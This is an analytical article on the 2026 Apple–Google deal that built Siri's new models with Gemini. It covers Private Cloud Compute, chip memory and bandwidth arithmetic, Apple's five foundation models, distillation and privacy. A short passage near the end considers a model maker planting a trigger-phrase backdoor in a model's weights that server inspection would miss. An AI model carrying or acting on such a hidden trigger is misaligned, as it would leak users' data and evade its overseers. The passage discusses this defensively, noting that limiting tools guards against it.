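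When Bloomberg's story appeared, one commentator quoted by Tsai in *White Label Gemini on Private Cloud Compute* suggested that Apple might deliberately share fully anonymised data with Google to help improve the model. Tsai found this hard to reconcile with Apple's privacy policy, which forbids service providers to use personal data for their own purposes. He also asked why Apple would build a system as elaborate as PCC and then break out of it on purpose. The technical obstacle seems stronger than the legal one. To collect the data, Apple would have had to change the software on the nodes and record the changed version in the transparency log before any phone would connect to it.

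Under the reported plan, users would therefore still have to trust Apple with their requests, as they had since 2024, but would not have to trust Google with them. Later reporting supports the idea that Google handed over a model. In March 2026, The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model* cited a person with direct knowledge who said that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres.

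### The joint statement of 12 January 2026

Apple and Google announced their partnership on a Monday. CNBC obtained a statement first, and Google then posted a four-sentence joint version on X and on its own news site. Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google* reports that both copies misspelled "AI" with a lower-case L, as if the text had been scanned.

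In the first, the companies announce that they will work together for several years and that Apple's next models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple's models will still carry its own name. The wording leaves open how Apple will use Gemini. Apple could adjust Gemini's weights or train new models on Gemini's outputs, and either result would be "based on" Gemini.

"Cloud technology" is even vaguer. It could mean the chips and data centres used to train the models, or the machines that would later answer users' questions. The grammar slightly favours training, because the sentence describes what the models are based on, and people don't normally say that a model is based on the machines that run it. But a company that wanted to keep the second possibility open could have used the same words.

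The second sentence says that the models will "help power" future features, which leaves room for other models alongside them. These features include a more personalised Siri "coming this year". That date is the statement's firmest commitment, because anyone could check at the end of the year whether it had been met.

The third gives Apple's public reason for choosing Google, which is that its technology was the most capable foundation available. Bloomberg's sources had said that Anthropic's model was better but Google's cost less, and price reportedly weighed heavily in the decision. In November, Gruber had offered a way to reconcile the two accounts. He thought Gemini and Claude were close in quality and Siri was at least two generations behind both, so Apple was choosing between two very good models and got a far better price on Google's. Google could also offer things that Anthropic lacked,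 such as the search index MacStories mentioned, which would matter for a Siri meant to answer questions about the world.

In the last sentence, the one about privacy, the companies say that Apple's AI features "will continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute" and that Apple will keep to its privacy standards. Until then every PCC node had been an Apple server in an Apple data centre, so "continue" suggested that nothing would change. Reporters often added that PCC belonged to Apple. CNBC wrote of "the company's private cloud compute", and 9to5Mac described the Gemini models as running on Apple's "own" PCC servers.

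The companies had not written that Apple would own the machines. Apple had defined Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 chiefly by five requirements, none of which is that Apple must own the data center. If another company's machines met those requirements, Apple could run PCC on them and the companies' sentence would remain true. Apple did this in June 2026, when it extended PCC to what it called "third-party data centers for the first time".

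The companies also did not explicitly promise that Google would receive no user data, and the word "data" does not appear in their statement. Readers inferred the promise from the mention of PCC, and some stated the inference as fact. AppleInsider (2026) wrote that Google itself had confirmed it would operate under PCC "and Apple's rules", and 9to5Mac concluded that Google would have no access to user data "by design". This was a reasonable reading of PCC's purpose, but a much less secure basis for concluding where the servers would be.

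The day after the announcement, The Information reported, again citing an anonymous source, that Apple could fine-tune Gemini on its own, training it further so that it answered as Apple wished. The source also said that the prototype's answers carried no Google or Gemini branding. As an example of what the model would add, the source said that if a user asked Siri to text their mother but had not labelled her in their contacts, Siri could search the messages to work out which contact was most likely to be her.

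The same source expected Siri to give fuller, more conversational replies to people who said they felt lonely or disheartened. 9to5Mac called this goal risky because of documented cases of vulnerable people harming themselves after talking to chatbots. Some of the most sensitive things people tell a device might then also go to a server.

### Objections to the deal

Elon Musk objected on X within hours, calling the deal "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google", which also controls Android and the Chrome browser. Musk's company xAI makes the competing model Grok. He had already sued Apple, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store, as Molla notes in *Tesla’s Elon Musk says AI deal with Apple gives Google “unreasonable concentration of power”*.

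In Bloomberg's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), Madhavi Singh, an antitrust scholar at Yale Law School, compared the deal with the agreement that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices. Users could switch search engines, but hardly anyone did, and in 2024 a federal judge found Google's agreements of this kind anticompetitive. Singh argued that Gemini's position might be harder to challenge, because it was unclear whether users would be able to change the model behind Siri. The deal might also weaken Apple's incentive to build a competing model, just as the court had found that the search payments weakened its incentive to build a search engine.

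She anticipated the main reply, that an AI model is a component and Apple may choose its supplier as it does for camera lenses. She answered that a model shapes what information people see, which makes it more like a search engine than a lens. She conceded that Siri was not yet a dominant route to AI and that the market for models looked competitive. She saw this as a catch-22, because courts want evidence of harm, and by the time there is any, the market is hard to repair.

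If the reported terms are right, the comparison with search is weaker than it looks. As the default search engine, Google receives the queries, shows its advertisements beside the results and puts its name on the page, whereas supplying a model on PCC would bring it a fee but no queries or branding. Apple could replace the model without users noticing, and reportedly hoped to. Singh's point about incentives still holds, because Apple's managers may well ask why they should spend more on a trillion-parameter model of their own if renting Gemini costs $1 billion a year.

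The low price also puzzled Gruber. Google was paying Apple more than $20 billion a year for search traffic, so he calculated that Apple was in effect getting a private copy of Gemini for a 5 percent reduction in that income. He suggested that Google might have agreed in order to keep OpenAI and Anthropic out.

Tsai thought Siri's main problem was slow and unreliable infrastructure, and he wasn't sure a better model would help with that. Neither company answered him or said much publicly. Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* called the announcement vague.

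### The contract and the earnings calls

In the week of the announcement, the *Financial Times*, citing one person familiar with the agreement, reported that the deal would be a cloud computing contract under which Apple could pay Google several billion dollars over time. Gene Munster, an analyst at Deepwater Asset Management, estimated the total at $5 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). That would cover five years at Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion a year, though neither company had said how long the contract ran.

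The reported cloud contract is weak evidence that Siri's requests would go to Google. Google's cloud division sells access to Gemini as well as computing time, and training a custom model on Google's chips would also count as a cloud service. The report is compatible with a plan to use Google's machines only before users began making requests.

Investors sought more detail about the arrangement on Apple's earnings call of 29 January, transcribed by Snell (2026) in *This is Tim*. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that Siri's new models should be thought of "as a collaboration with Google" and that Apple would continue "to do some of our own stuff". He repeated that Apple would run on the device and in PCC, but would not release the details of the arrangement.

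Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan came closest to asking about the servers when he asked whether the collaboration changed Apple's intention to use its private cloud. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, declined to discuss the agreement. He then said, about capital spending in general, that Apple used "a combination of first and third party capacity" for data centres. He did not say whether PCC would use third-party capacity, although the question gave him an easy opportunity to rule it out.

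Another analyst, Richard Kramer of Arete Research, asked whether Apple had reserved enough data centre capacity for widespread use of Siri, since it was not increasing its spending as sharply as the big cloud companies. Cook answered that demand was hard to estimate and that Apple "either have or are putting capacity in for it", but did not say whose data centres he meant. Earlier in the call he had mentioned that Apple was shipping servers for Apple Intelligence from a new factory in Houston, so it was still adding capacity of its own.

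On 4 February, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, said he was pleased to be collaborating with Apple "as their preferred Cloud provider" and on the next Apple Foundation Models. Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, used almost identical words, which suggests that the companies had agreed on the wording. The January statement had not included the phrase "preferred Cloud provider". The phrase described a commercial relationship beyond the models but did not specify what Apple would run on Google's cloud.

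When an analyst asked how Google would share in the success of partnerships such as the one on Siri, Schindler talked about search advertising and did not mention Apple.

Apple's executives were promising Private Cloud Compute (PCC), while Google's were describing their company as Apple's cloud provider. They could both be right if some PCC nodes were in Google's data centres. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of the January reporting from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already raised that possibility. It lists two successive models, a version of Gemini modified for Apple's own servers and a more capable one, due later in 2026, that might run on Google's.

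## February to early June 2026: why Apple's own servers were not enough

Nine days after the joint statement, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were discussing whether to run a future Siri on Google's servers. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026), a Siri update due soon would still run the custom 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Apple's PCC servers. A later chatbot, code-named Campos, would need a stronger Google model, "comparable to Gemini 3", which the companies might run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Chatbot May Run on Google Servers* (2026) described this as a major departure for Apple.

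In early March, The Information reported that Google had looked into "setting up servers inside its data centers" for the new Siri. AInauten's *Apple Discusses Google Hosting New Siri as Need for Cloud Help Grows* reprints the story's opening, in which two unnamed people said that Apple had asked for this and that the servers would have to meet Apple's privacy standards.

Yet Apple already seemed to have plenty of servers. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers*, which summarized The Information's report, Apple was using only about 10 percent of PCC's capacity on average, and some servers meant for PCC were still in warehouses. AppleInsider called The Information's report inconsistent.

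### How Apple could have idle servers and still be short

The 10 percent figure was an average from before the new Siri's launch, but a service needs enough servers for its busiest hour. If load in that hour was three times the average (an assumed figure), PCC was using about 30 percent of its capacity. Demand could then grow a little more than threefold before requests began to queue. In *Siri’s Upgrade Could Depend on Google’s Infrastructure*, Ticong (2026) expected longer conversations and multi-step tasks to send far more requests to the cloud.

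The bigger problem was that the idle servers used chips Apple had designed for consumer devices, which The Information reported were poorly suited to a model as large as Gemini. Apple could therefore have far more capacity than its old model needed but still too little for the new one. Suppose Apple had 7,000 such chips, 6,300 of them idle, and each could hold one copy of the 150-billion-parameter model it was then running. If each copy of the new model needed seven chips, the idle chips would hold only 900 copies, and each copy would take longer to answer.

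PCC servers also took longer to update than others, a drawback for a product that changes often. Outside PCC, Apple's teams bought servers separately, and one team could not use another's spare capacity. Igor Naverniouk, a former Apple engineer who had worked on the new Siri, said that at Apple "technology choices are siloed". Apple had been trying to pool its servers since at least 2013, and two people in turn had taken on the job, failed and left. Patrick Gates, who had pioneered the idea of putting Apple's chips in data centres, had also left. By the time Apple realised it needed the cloud for AI, its AI infrastructure was "beginning to decay", and it was retiring its old NVIDIA servers.

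Apple was already Google's largest corporate cloud customer in 2021, AppleInsider notes, and used Google's cloud for online storage and for training its own models. Answering Siri's questions there was more sensitive because the server has to read them. Federighi repeatedly vetoed Google's cloud for AI computing on privacy grounds, until Google made security changes in 2023 that satisfied Apple. In 2024, he still called it essential for privacy that Apple Intelligence use only Apple's servers, according to AppleInsider's *Revamped Siri will tap Nvidia chips for fast private cloud computing* (2026).

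### Whether the model would fit in memory

In February 2026, 9to5Mac reported that PCC had been running on the M2 Ultra, a chip from June 2023. Apple sold the M2 Ultra in desktop computers with up to 192 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, has about 180 gigabytes, and a standard server holds eight B200s, or 1.44 terabytes in total.

The table shows how many of each it would take to hold the 1.2-trillion-parameter model Bloomberg had described. It assumes PCC's chips have the full 192 gigabytes and counts only the weights.

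| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | M2 Ultra chips needed | Eight-B200 servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 terabytes | 13 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.2 terabytes | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 terabytes | 4 | 1 |

Using fewer bits means rounding each weight more coarsely, which can make the answers worse. Apple trains its models to account for the rounding and says it compresses them substantially while keeping their accuracy high. A server also needs memory for the data it stores about each conversation in progress. At 8 bits, the eight B200s would have 240 gigabytes left for this, and the seven M2 Ultras would have 144, minus what the operating system used.

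The two therefore hold about the same amount per chip. Memory alone would not have ruled out Apple's own servers, because PCC can already divide a job among nodes, so Apple could have spread the model over several M2 Ultras. The M3 Ultra, which Apple released in 2025 but had not adopted for PCC, could take 512 gigabytes of memory, so two of them would have held the 4-bit version.

Apple has not published the size of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that eventually went to Google's data centres, and it may be larger than this. According to 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Nvidia chips*, The Information reported on 28 May that the full Gemini model had "trillions of parameters" and that Apple had struggled to make it work on PCC. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters would need 11 M2 Ultras or two of the NVIDIA servers.

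### Why it would have been slow

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them, and it must fetch the relevant weights again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can fetch per second, therefore limits how fast the model can generate text.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the fetching because the chip needs only the few experts picked for the current token. The others must still be kept in memory, because a small part of the model called a router selects experts again at every layer. Leaving them on a disk would save memory but make the model far too slow. Apple says that even on its own devices, the connection between storage and memory is too slow to swap weights for each token.

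A rough calculation shows what this means for Siri. Assume, as before, that the model uses about 38 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 38 gigabytes to fetch:

- An M2 Ultra has a bandwidth of 800 gigabytes per second, so the fetching takes 38/800 of a second, or about 0.05 seconds. That allows at most 21 tokens per second.
- A B200 has a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, which allows about 210 tokens per second. Eight of them sharing the work perfectly could reach about 1,700.
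- If the model were not a mixture of experts, it would have to fetch all 1.2 terabytes for each token, and the M2 Ultra would need 1.5 seconds per token.

Seven M2 Ultras wouldn't necessarily produce an answer seven times faster than one. If each chip holds some of the layers, the chips work one after another, and each token still takes the full 0.05 seconds. If every layer is split across the chips, they can work at the same time, but they have to exchange results at every layer. NVIDIA's servers have very fast links between the chips for this purpose.

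Twenty-one tokens per second would be tolerable for a simple answer, because it is faster than most people read. It would be much worse for a request like the watch party, where the model has to plan searches and work through the results before replying. If the model first wrote 500 tokens of plans and notes, the user would wait at least 24 seconds on Apple's chips running the layers in turn, against a theoretical 0.3 seconds on the eight B200s. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve both times. Real systems are slower than these limits, and a long email thread adds more delay because the model has to read it first. Reading speed depends more on how fast a chip calculates than on its bandwidth, and NVIDIA's lead in calculation speed is even larger.

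The Information reported on 3 June that Apple had tried a modified version of Gemini on its own servers and found that it ran too slowly, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Overhauled Siri Will Reportedly Run on Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (2026). This is consistent with the calculation, but the summaries of the report don't give the model's speed or size, so they can't confirm it.

### The options

Apple had promised the new Siri for 2026, which left it little time. Its main options compare roughly as follows:

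| Option | Privacy | Speed | Time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model on existing PCC servers | No new company to trust | Good | Short |
| New Apple server chips | No new company to trust | Unknown | Too long, by the reported schedule |
| Google's TPUs | Google would make the chips and run the data centre | Good | Chips available, PCC protections still to build |
| NVIDIA GPUs at Google | Google would run the data centre, but NVIDIA would make the AI chips | Good, with a small loss from encryption | Chips available, PCC protections still to build |

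The smaller model was the safest choice, and Apple was well placed to make one. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* explains that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres, so it could train a small model to imitate Gemini's internal calculations as well as its answers, which can work better. The report's source warned that the process could be tricky because Apple's aims for Siri did not always match Gemini's strengths. Apple also considered buying Liquid AI, a start-up that specialises in running models on devices.

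In Apple's own tests, graders' overall satisfaction with text answers was about 10 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud, the smaller general model that runs on Apple's chips. That is a modest gain for the work of extending PCC to another company's data centres. But Apple reserves the larger model for complex reasoning and tasks that use tools, and it published no separate score for tool use. The gap may be wider for tool use, because a mistake early in a plan can spoil every later step.

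New chips of its own would have let Apple keep control of everything. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Apple to start mass-producing dedicated AI server chips in the second half of 2026 and to deploy them in 2027, too late for Siri AI. The M5 Ultra, which Apple (2026) called its most powerful chip ever, came out on 25 August, less than three weeks before Siri AI.

Apple was planning to put M5 chips in PCC, but a plain M5 would not have solved the problem. Digital Citizen's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Server Allegedly Uses Multiple M5 Chips* describes an unconfirmed August leak showing a server with many M5 modules, and lists a memory bandwidth of 153.6 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of the M2 Ultra's. Such a server could answer many small requests at once, but it would be poorly suited to running a very large model. According to Cult of Mac, it was unclear whether the chip was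 a standard M5 or an M5 Ultra.

TPUs were the obvious technical choice, since Google designs the chips and the model to work together. Apple had also used them for the first stage of training. But they raised a privacy problem, and in March heise online's *Siri could move to Google Cloud* said it remained to be seen how any form of PCC could work on them. Critics had already objected that Apple was both chip maker and operator in the original PCC. With TPUs, Google, the company Apple most needed to keep out, would have held both roles.

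Using NVIDIA's GPUs divides those roles, so Google could read what the GPUs were processing only through a flaw in NVIDIA's protection or with NVIDIA's help. This is probably the best argument for Apple's choice, though Apple gave no reason in its announcement for preferring NVIDIA. The encryption slows the model only slightly, according to the 28 May report.

Apple could also have put NVIDIA's chips in its own data centres, which would have kept requests off Google's premises. AppleInsider recalls a 2025 rumour that Apple was buying 250 of NVIDIA's NVL72 servers at around $4 million each, a total of $1 billion. AppleInsider thought the June report made the rumour more credible, but that report was about Google's chips and is weak evidence of what Apple had bought.

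Nobody knew how popular the new Siri would be, and AppleInsider argued that renting servers let Apple add capacity as demand grew, without waiting months or years to build its own. But rented capacity costs money for every request. In November 2026, MacRumors reported that Apple had begun testing a free daily allowance for AI features that need a server, with an option to pay for more. The limits also apply to Image Playground, whose image model runs on Apple's own chips. PCC may therefore have had less spare capacity by then, or Apple may simply have wanted to charge heavy users.

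### What the reports got right

Until late spring, the reports pointed to TPUs. Bloomberg had named them in January, and heise online still expected them in March. These reports may have described the talks correctly at the time.

On 28 May The Information reported that Apple had approved NVIDIA's encryption technology "in recent weeks". The next day Ryan Whitwam, in an article that Tsai excerpts, concluded that Siri's harder tasks would probably go to Google's cloud but would not run on TPUs. On 3 June The Information identified the chip as the Blackwell B200, with the encryption switched on. 9to5Mac's *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* quotes The Information as saying it was "unclear" how PCC would fit into the launch.

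Five days later, on 8 June, Apple confirmed that its most demanding AI tasks would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and that it would extend PCC to those machines. NVIDIA and Google Cloud both said the GPUs were from the Blackwell family, which includes the B200, but neither specified which Blackwell chip.

The approval "in recent weeks" was probably a final decision on work begun much earlier, because the model Apple presented was already optimised for NVIDIA's chips. The security work was less advanced. Apple said the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, while people were already testing the new software.

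## June 2026: the five models and what came from Google

The model that Apple placed in Google's data centres was one of five it introduced on 8 June. The other four run on Apple's own chips. In its post on the models, Apple called the whole family "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but did not say how much of the work Google did.

| Model | Published size | Main tasks | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
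| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | Everyday text and image understanding | Devices with at least 8 GB of memory |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time | Siri's new voices, dictation | Devices with at least 12 GB of memory |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed | PCC on Apple silicon |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Creating and editing images | PCC on Apple silicon |
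| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | Complex reasoning and tasks that use tools | PCC on Google Cloud |

iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* reports the memory requirements, which in June limited AFM 3 Core Advanced to three iPhones (the 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the Air) and to newer Macs and iPads.

### How the models work

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, so it uses all its weights for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has nearly seven times as many weights, too many to fit in a phone's memory. Apple therefore keeps them in flash storage, alongside the phone's photos and apps, and copies only some into memory.

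When a prompt arrives, a small network picks the experts that suit it. The device loads those experts from flash and combines them with shared experts that stay in memory. The result works like a dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The machine-learning researcher Awni Hannun, quoted by Tsai in *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026), explained that an ordinary mixture of experts switches experts for every token, while Apple's model picks them "once per query". This is slightly simplified, because the model also picks again as it writes. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) found that this happened about every 32 tokens on a MacBook Pro.

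Simon also found that the file of experts takes up 4.95 gigabytes. For 20 billion parameters, that is 4.95 × 8 / 20, or about 2 bits each. Apple had already described 2-bit compression for its earlier on-device model in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). At 2 bits, 4 billion active parameters take up 1 gigabyte. Assuming the flash storage delivers 5 gigabytes per second, loading them takes 0.2 seconds. Loading them for every token would limit the model to 5 tokens per second, but loading them once every 32 tokens adds only about 0.006 seconds per token. The actual loading time is even shorter, because the shared experts are already in memory.

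In Simon's test, the model and its safety checks used 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class. Running the model on the device helps privacy because a request that never leaves the device needs no protection on a server. But harder requests still have to go to a server. Apple's developer guide advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, and the model came last of four on Simon's 20 maths problems.

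Many of those go to AFM 3 Cloud. It uses the parallel-track mixture of experts, a design Apple introduced in 2025 that reduces how often the chips sharing a model have to exchange results. The design divides the model into several smaller ones, called tracks, which run side by side and exchange results only at certain points. In a model with 48 layers (again an assumed number), tracks that exchanged results after every fourth layer would do so 12 times per token instead of 48. The design also mixes layers that process the whole text with layers that process only nearby words, which reduces computation on a long email thread.

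Apple says its changes for 2026 make training more stable and help the model recall details from the text it is given. Siri needs that ability to find a confirmation number in months of correspondence.

Apple published no description of AFM 3 Cloud Pro's architecture.

### What Google contributed

Apple ran the first stage of training on Google's TPUs, and it says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before they diverged. It then trained them on example answers and used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Finally, it compressed each model for the chips it would run on.

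Apple's post does not mention Gemini, although the "synthetic data" it lists as training material could include text that Gemini wrote. The first-hand source for Gemini's role is Subramanya's talk to reporters on 8 June, which 9to5Mac transcribed. His remark about refining models with outputs from Gemini's frontier (most capable) models applied only to the four models for Apple's chips. The transcript mistakenly has "outwards" for "outputs", which MacRumors corrects. About AFM 3 Cloud Pro, he said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models".

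Later accounts blurred the difference. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five models as distilled from Gemini, which goes further than Subramanya did. It also credits him with the phrase "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", which is MacRumors' own interpretation of his remarks. That interpretation is reasonable for the four models he was discussing.

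Nobody outside the two companies has shown whether any of the five models contains Gemini weights. It is less likely for AFM 3 Core Advanced and AFM 3 Cloud, because both use architectures from Apple's own research. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* points out that Apple's researchers submitted their paper on the method behind Core Advanced in January 2025, a year before the agreement with Google. Weights work only in the architecture they were trained in. Engineers can convert them to another, but the converted model usually needs a good deal more training.

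Simon did find one trace of Google in AFM 3 Core Advanced. Its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. A tokenizer contains no weights, so Apple could have adopted it without taking anything else.

Distillation would have given Apple a good reason to do so. At each step, a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "the match starts at", a large model might give 60 percent to "eight", 30 percent to "seven" and 10 percent to "noon". If Apple recorded only the finished text, its small model would learn only from the word "eight". With the probabilities, it would also learn that "seven" was a sensible alternative and "noon" a poor one. The two models' lists of probabilities line up only if both models split text into the same tokens.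 It is unknown whether Apple had these probabilities or whether Gemini uses exactly Gemma's vocabulary, but the shared tokenizer fits distillation at least as well as it fits copied weights.

Simon could not settle the question by looking inside the model, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. Instead, he observed from outside which parts of the file it read, how much power it drew and how it counted text. Even someone who extracted the weights would have no copy of Gemini to compare them with.

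AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most likely of the five to have begun as Gemini. Subramanya left it out of his remark about refinement and compared its quality to Gemini's. The Information had reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini itself and had tried a modified version on its own servers. The German site MacTechNews, in *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, sorted the five models under the headings "four times Apple" and "once Google". MacStories at first guessed that Apple had based AFM 3 Cloud Pro on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, and named likely Google originals for the other two server models. The guess is missing from a later version of the article, so it deserves little weight.

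Apple's sentence about the common foundation counts against this. Taken literally, it means that if AFM 3 Cloud Pro started from Gemini's weights, the other four models did too. But a dense model with 3 billion parameters and a far larger mixture of experts can't start as the same file, so the "foundation" may be a network that Apple cut down or enlarged, or just shared data and methods. AFM 3 Cloud Pro could still plausibly be a version of Gemini adapted for Apple, though the case for this rests largely on what Apple's executives didn't say.

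### How good the models are

In Apple's main tests, in-house graders compared two answers to the same prompt, one from a new model and one from its predecessor, and chose the better one. They judged whether an answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented. The last column below, presumably ties, is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Comparison with the older system | New preferred | Old preferred | Neither |
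|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

AFM 3 Cloud's result on text is very strong. When graders had a preference, they chose it about 88 percent of the time. For AFM 3 Core's image understanding, Apple reported only a figure that excludes ties, "more than 61 percent". The comparable figure for AFM 3 Cloud would be about 80 percent. The 37.8 percent in the table is lower because it is a share of all comparisons, including ties.

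In other tests, graders scored each answer separately. Overall satisfaction was about 36 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for the 2025 server model. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by roughly 10 percent on text and 14 percent on both image understanding and maths. These are relative gains, so a 10 percent gain could mean going from 60 satisfactory answers in 100 to 66. Apple did not publish the starting scores. If satisfaction is a share of answers, and if Apple used the same prompts throughout, the two gains on text combine to about 50 percent. The 2025 model could then have satisfied the graders at most about two-thirds of the time, since no model can score above 100 percent.

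In June 2026 Apple compared the new models only with its own, which was an easy standard to meet. Apple (2025) had also compared the previous generation with other companies' models. Without such a comparison, readers can't use Apple's figures to check Subramanya's statement that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Gemini. Apple did not publish the number of prompts or graders, or say whether the graders knew which model had written which answer. It also tested versions that it was still improving, three months before users got the finished Siri AI.

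Apple promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but the report does not appear to have come out by early December. Apple published the equivalent 2025 report on 17 July, about five weeks after its developer conference. Simon's study, published on 25 October, relied on the June post and the 2025 report. Apple had not issued AFM 3 Core Advanced with a model card, the summary a developer normally publishes with a model, so Simon assembled his own. Apple has still not published the sizes of the server models or said what the common foundation is.

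### Whether Siri AI is Gemini

The press had trouble describing the arrangement. MacRumors published *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) on 8 June and "Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant" the next day. Welch reported Apple's denials but also wrote that Google's Gemini models "underpinned" many of the new features.

Federighi made four denials to reporters, some broader than others. The first was that no code from Google's Gemini app runs on Apple's devices. Outsiders can check this denial more easily than the others because the software is on their own machines. Simon traced requests to the on-device model on his Mac and found that they passed through a chain of Apple programs.

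The second statement, that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, does not rule out the custom Gemini model that Bloomberg reported in November 2025.

In his third denial, he said Apple doesn't use "the infrastructure and means" by which Google deploys models to customers. Taken broadly, that can't be right, because AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google Cloud. He presumably meant the software Google uses to run Gemini as a service.

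Finally, he said that Siri does not use Google Search "or anything like that as the foundation of our system". For current events and general knowledge, it relies on the World Knowledge Service, which Apple has been building for years. His wording does not rule out occasional use of an outside search engine.

AppleInsider went beyond Apple's statements when it wrote that Apple had confirmed the result was "pure Apple technology and code" and that users "never touch a drop of Google code". Federighi had ruled out only the code of Google's app. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) overstated Google's role, describing the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google Cloud. That size is Bloomberg's unconfirmed figure from before the agreement, and only Siri's most demanding requests are meant for Google Cloud.

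The claim that "Siri is not Gemini" is therefore well supported for the assistant but at best half true for the models. Apple's vice president of AI said that four of the five models were trained using Gemini's answers, and Apple has not explained where the fifth came from.

### What a model's origin can do to privacy

Even if AFM 3 Cloud Pro is Gemini with some further training by Apple, Google would not receive users' requests as a result, because model weights do not send data to the company that trained them. Google's ability to read a request would depend on how well the servers are protected, as it would if Apple had trained the whole model itself.

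From 2026, the framework that app developers use to access Apple's models also accepts models from other companies, including Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic says that requests made with its package go directly from the app to Anthropic and that Apple does not see them. An app that used Google's Gemini service in the same way would presumably send its users' text to Google. The model could be closely related to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but the privacy consequences would be very different because Google would be running the software.

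Personal data could also reach Google through training. The training data for the first stage had to be on Google's machines, because the TPUs are there. Apple said in June that it does not train its models on private personal data or users' interactions, so this data should have included neither. In October, however, MacRumors reported that a test version of tvOS 27.2, the software for Apple's television box, contained text for a new setting that would let Apple collect what users type and say to Siri to "help improve foundation models and Siri." People can presumably refuse, but Apple's June statement included no exception for those who agree. It is not known whether Apple would use Google's chips to train on what it collected.

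A distilled model learns its teacher's habits as well as its skills, and some of those habits can affect privacy. For example, if Gemini tended to plan web searches that included unnecessary personal details, such as a friend's full name alongside an illness, a model that Apple trained on many of those plans would probably learn to do the same. The name would then leave the protected server in a search that the user never saw. This could happen without Google intending it or knowing about it. Nobody has reported such a habit in Siri AI.

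Apple has ways to correct inherited behaviour. It trains the models further, employs native speakers to try to provoke bad answers, and runs separate safety models beside the main one. Simon found two of these safety models on his Mac, each with 300 million parameters. They run in their own process, so Apple can update them without changing the main model. Their names suggest that they screen for harmful content rather than for searches that reveal too much.

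Deliberate sabotage is a more remote possibility. A model's maker could in principle train it to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. Inspecting the published server software would not reveal this, because the behaviour would be in the model's weights. The model would still need a tool to send data out, so limiting its tools protects users against planted faults as well as accidental ones. There is no sign that Google has done this, and doing so would risk a contract reportedly worth billions of dollars.

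Apple's dependence on Google is more certain. The four models for Apple's chips would keep working if the partnership ended, and the two on the device would do so even without a server. But they would become outdated, and to build successors of the same quality, Apple would need another supply of training chips and another strong model to learn from, unless its own research had caught up. Apple would also need somewhere else to run AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Because Apple optimised that model for NVIDIA's GPUs, it could presumably run in any data centre that had them and met PCC's requirements. This dependence gives Google bargaining power over price and timing. It would give Google access to requests only if Apple agreed to weaken PCC in return for something it needed, and even then phones would accept the changed server software only after Apple had entered it in the public log.

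## June 2026: how Private Cloud Compute was extended to Google's data centres

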